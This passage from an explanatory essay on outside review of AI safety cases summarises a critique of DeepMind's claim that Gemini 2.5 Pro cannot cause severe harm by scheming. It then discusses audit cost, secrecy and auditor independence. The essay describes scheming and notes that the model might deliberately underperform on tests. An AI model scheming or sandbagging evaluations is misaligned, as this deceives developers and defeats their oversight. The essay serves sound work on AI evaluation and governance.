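Outsiders can also examine the argument a developer makes from its evidence. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six people spent about one day a week on the review for three months and had little contact with DeepMind.

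DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a basic understanding of its own circumstances. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

The reviewers found the first part not well supported. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm. The reviewers responded with two accidents in which nobody was hiding anything. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. A model with access to systems like these might not need much stealth to do severe harm.

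The CrowdStrike example is better than the Knight Capital one. DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers used their own threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion.

On the second part, the reviewers applied the logic of a likelihood ratio to the test results, but gave their answers in words because they thought any figures would be too subjective. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

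They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" in the safety case meant deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The answer greatly affects how much damage a scheming model could do.

DeepMind could fairly object that the reviewers judged the paper by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a model. The reviewers said it was unclear whether DeepMind had used it for such a decision or meant it as research. They also praised its clarity and thought its gaps were typical of the field. The review showed that the safety case warranted less confidence than its main claim suggested, but not that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers could reach this conclusion only because DeepMind had published its reasoning.

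### Cost, secrecy and who pays the auditor

Cost is a weak objection to outside review, at least for large developers. The DeepMind review took about four person-months. Even at $30,000 per person-month, it would cost $120,000, or about 0.02% of the revenue at which Illinois's audit rule begins to apply.

Time is a bigger problem, because the review took three months and Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 5 after 60 days. Reviewers could work faster with more people and closer contact with the developer. They could also concentrate on what stays in place when the model changes, such as safeguards, logging and the rules for classifying incidents, which are better suited to an annual audit than any one model is.

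Companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. An AI agent's logs contain customers' private files, and a detailed account of an attack could help someone repeat it. Illinois lets a developer require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises without taking notes. The DeepMind reviewers suggest that a developer should at least say that confidential evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. Customers then have to trust those reviewers, but no longer have to rely on the company alone.

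Harsh reviews may also discourage companies from publishing anything. The DeepMind reviewers acknowledge this risk and say they tried to keep their criticism constructive. Laws that require publication would reduce the risk, because a company could no longer avoid criticism by not publishing.

The conflict of interest is the hardest objection to answer, because companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particle pollution. Independent teams repeated the measurements and found that 59% did.

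For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other teams recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

Illinois has adopted only part of this design. A developer and its auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The Act also doesn't require anyone to repeat the auditor's checks.
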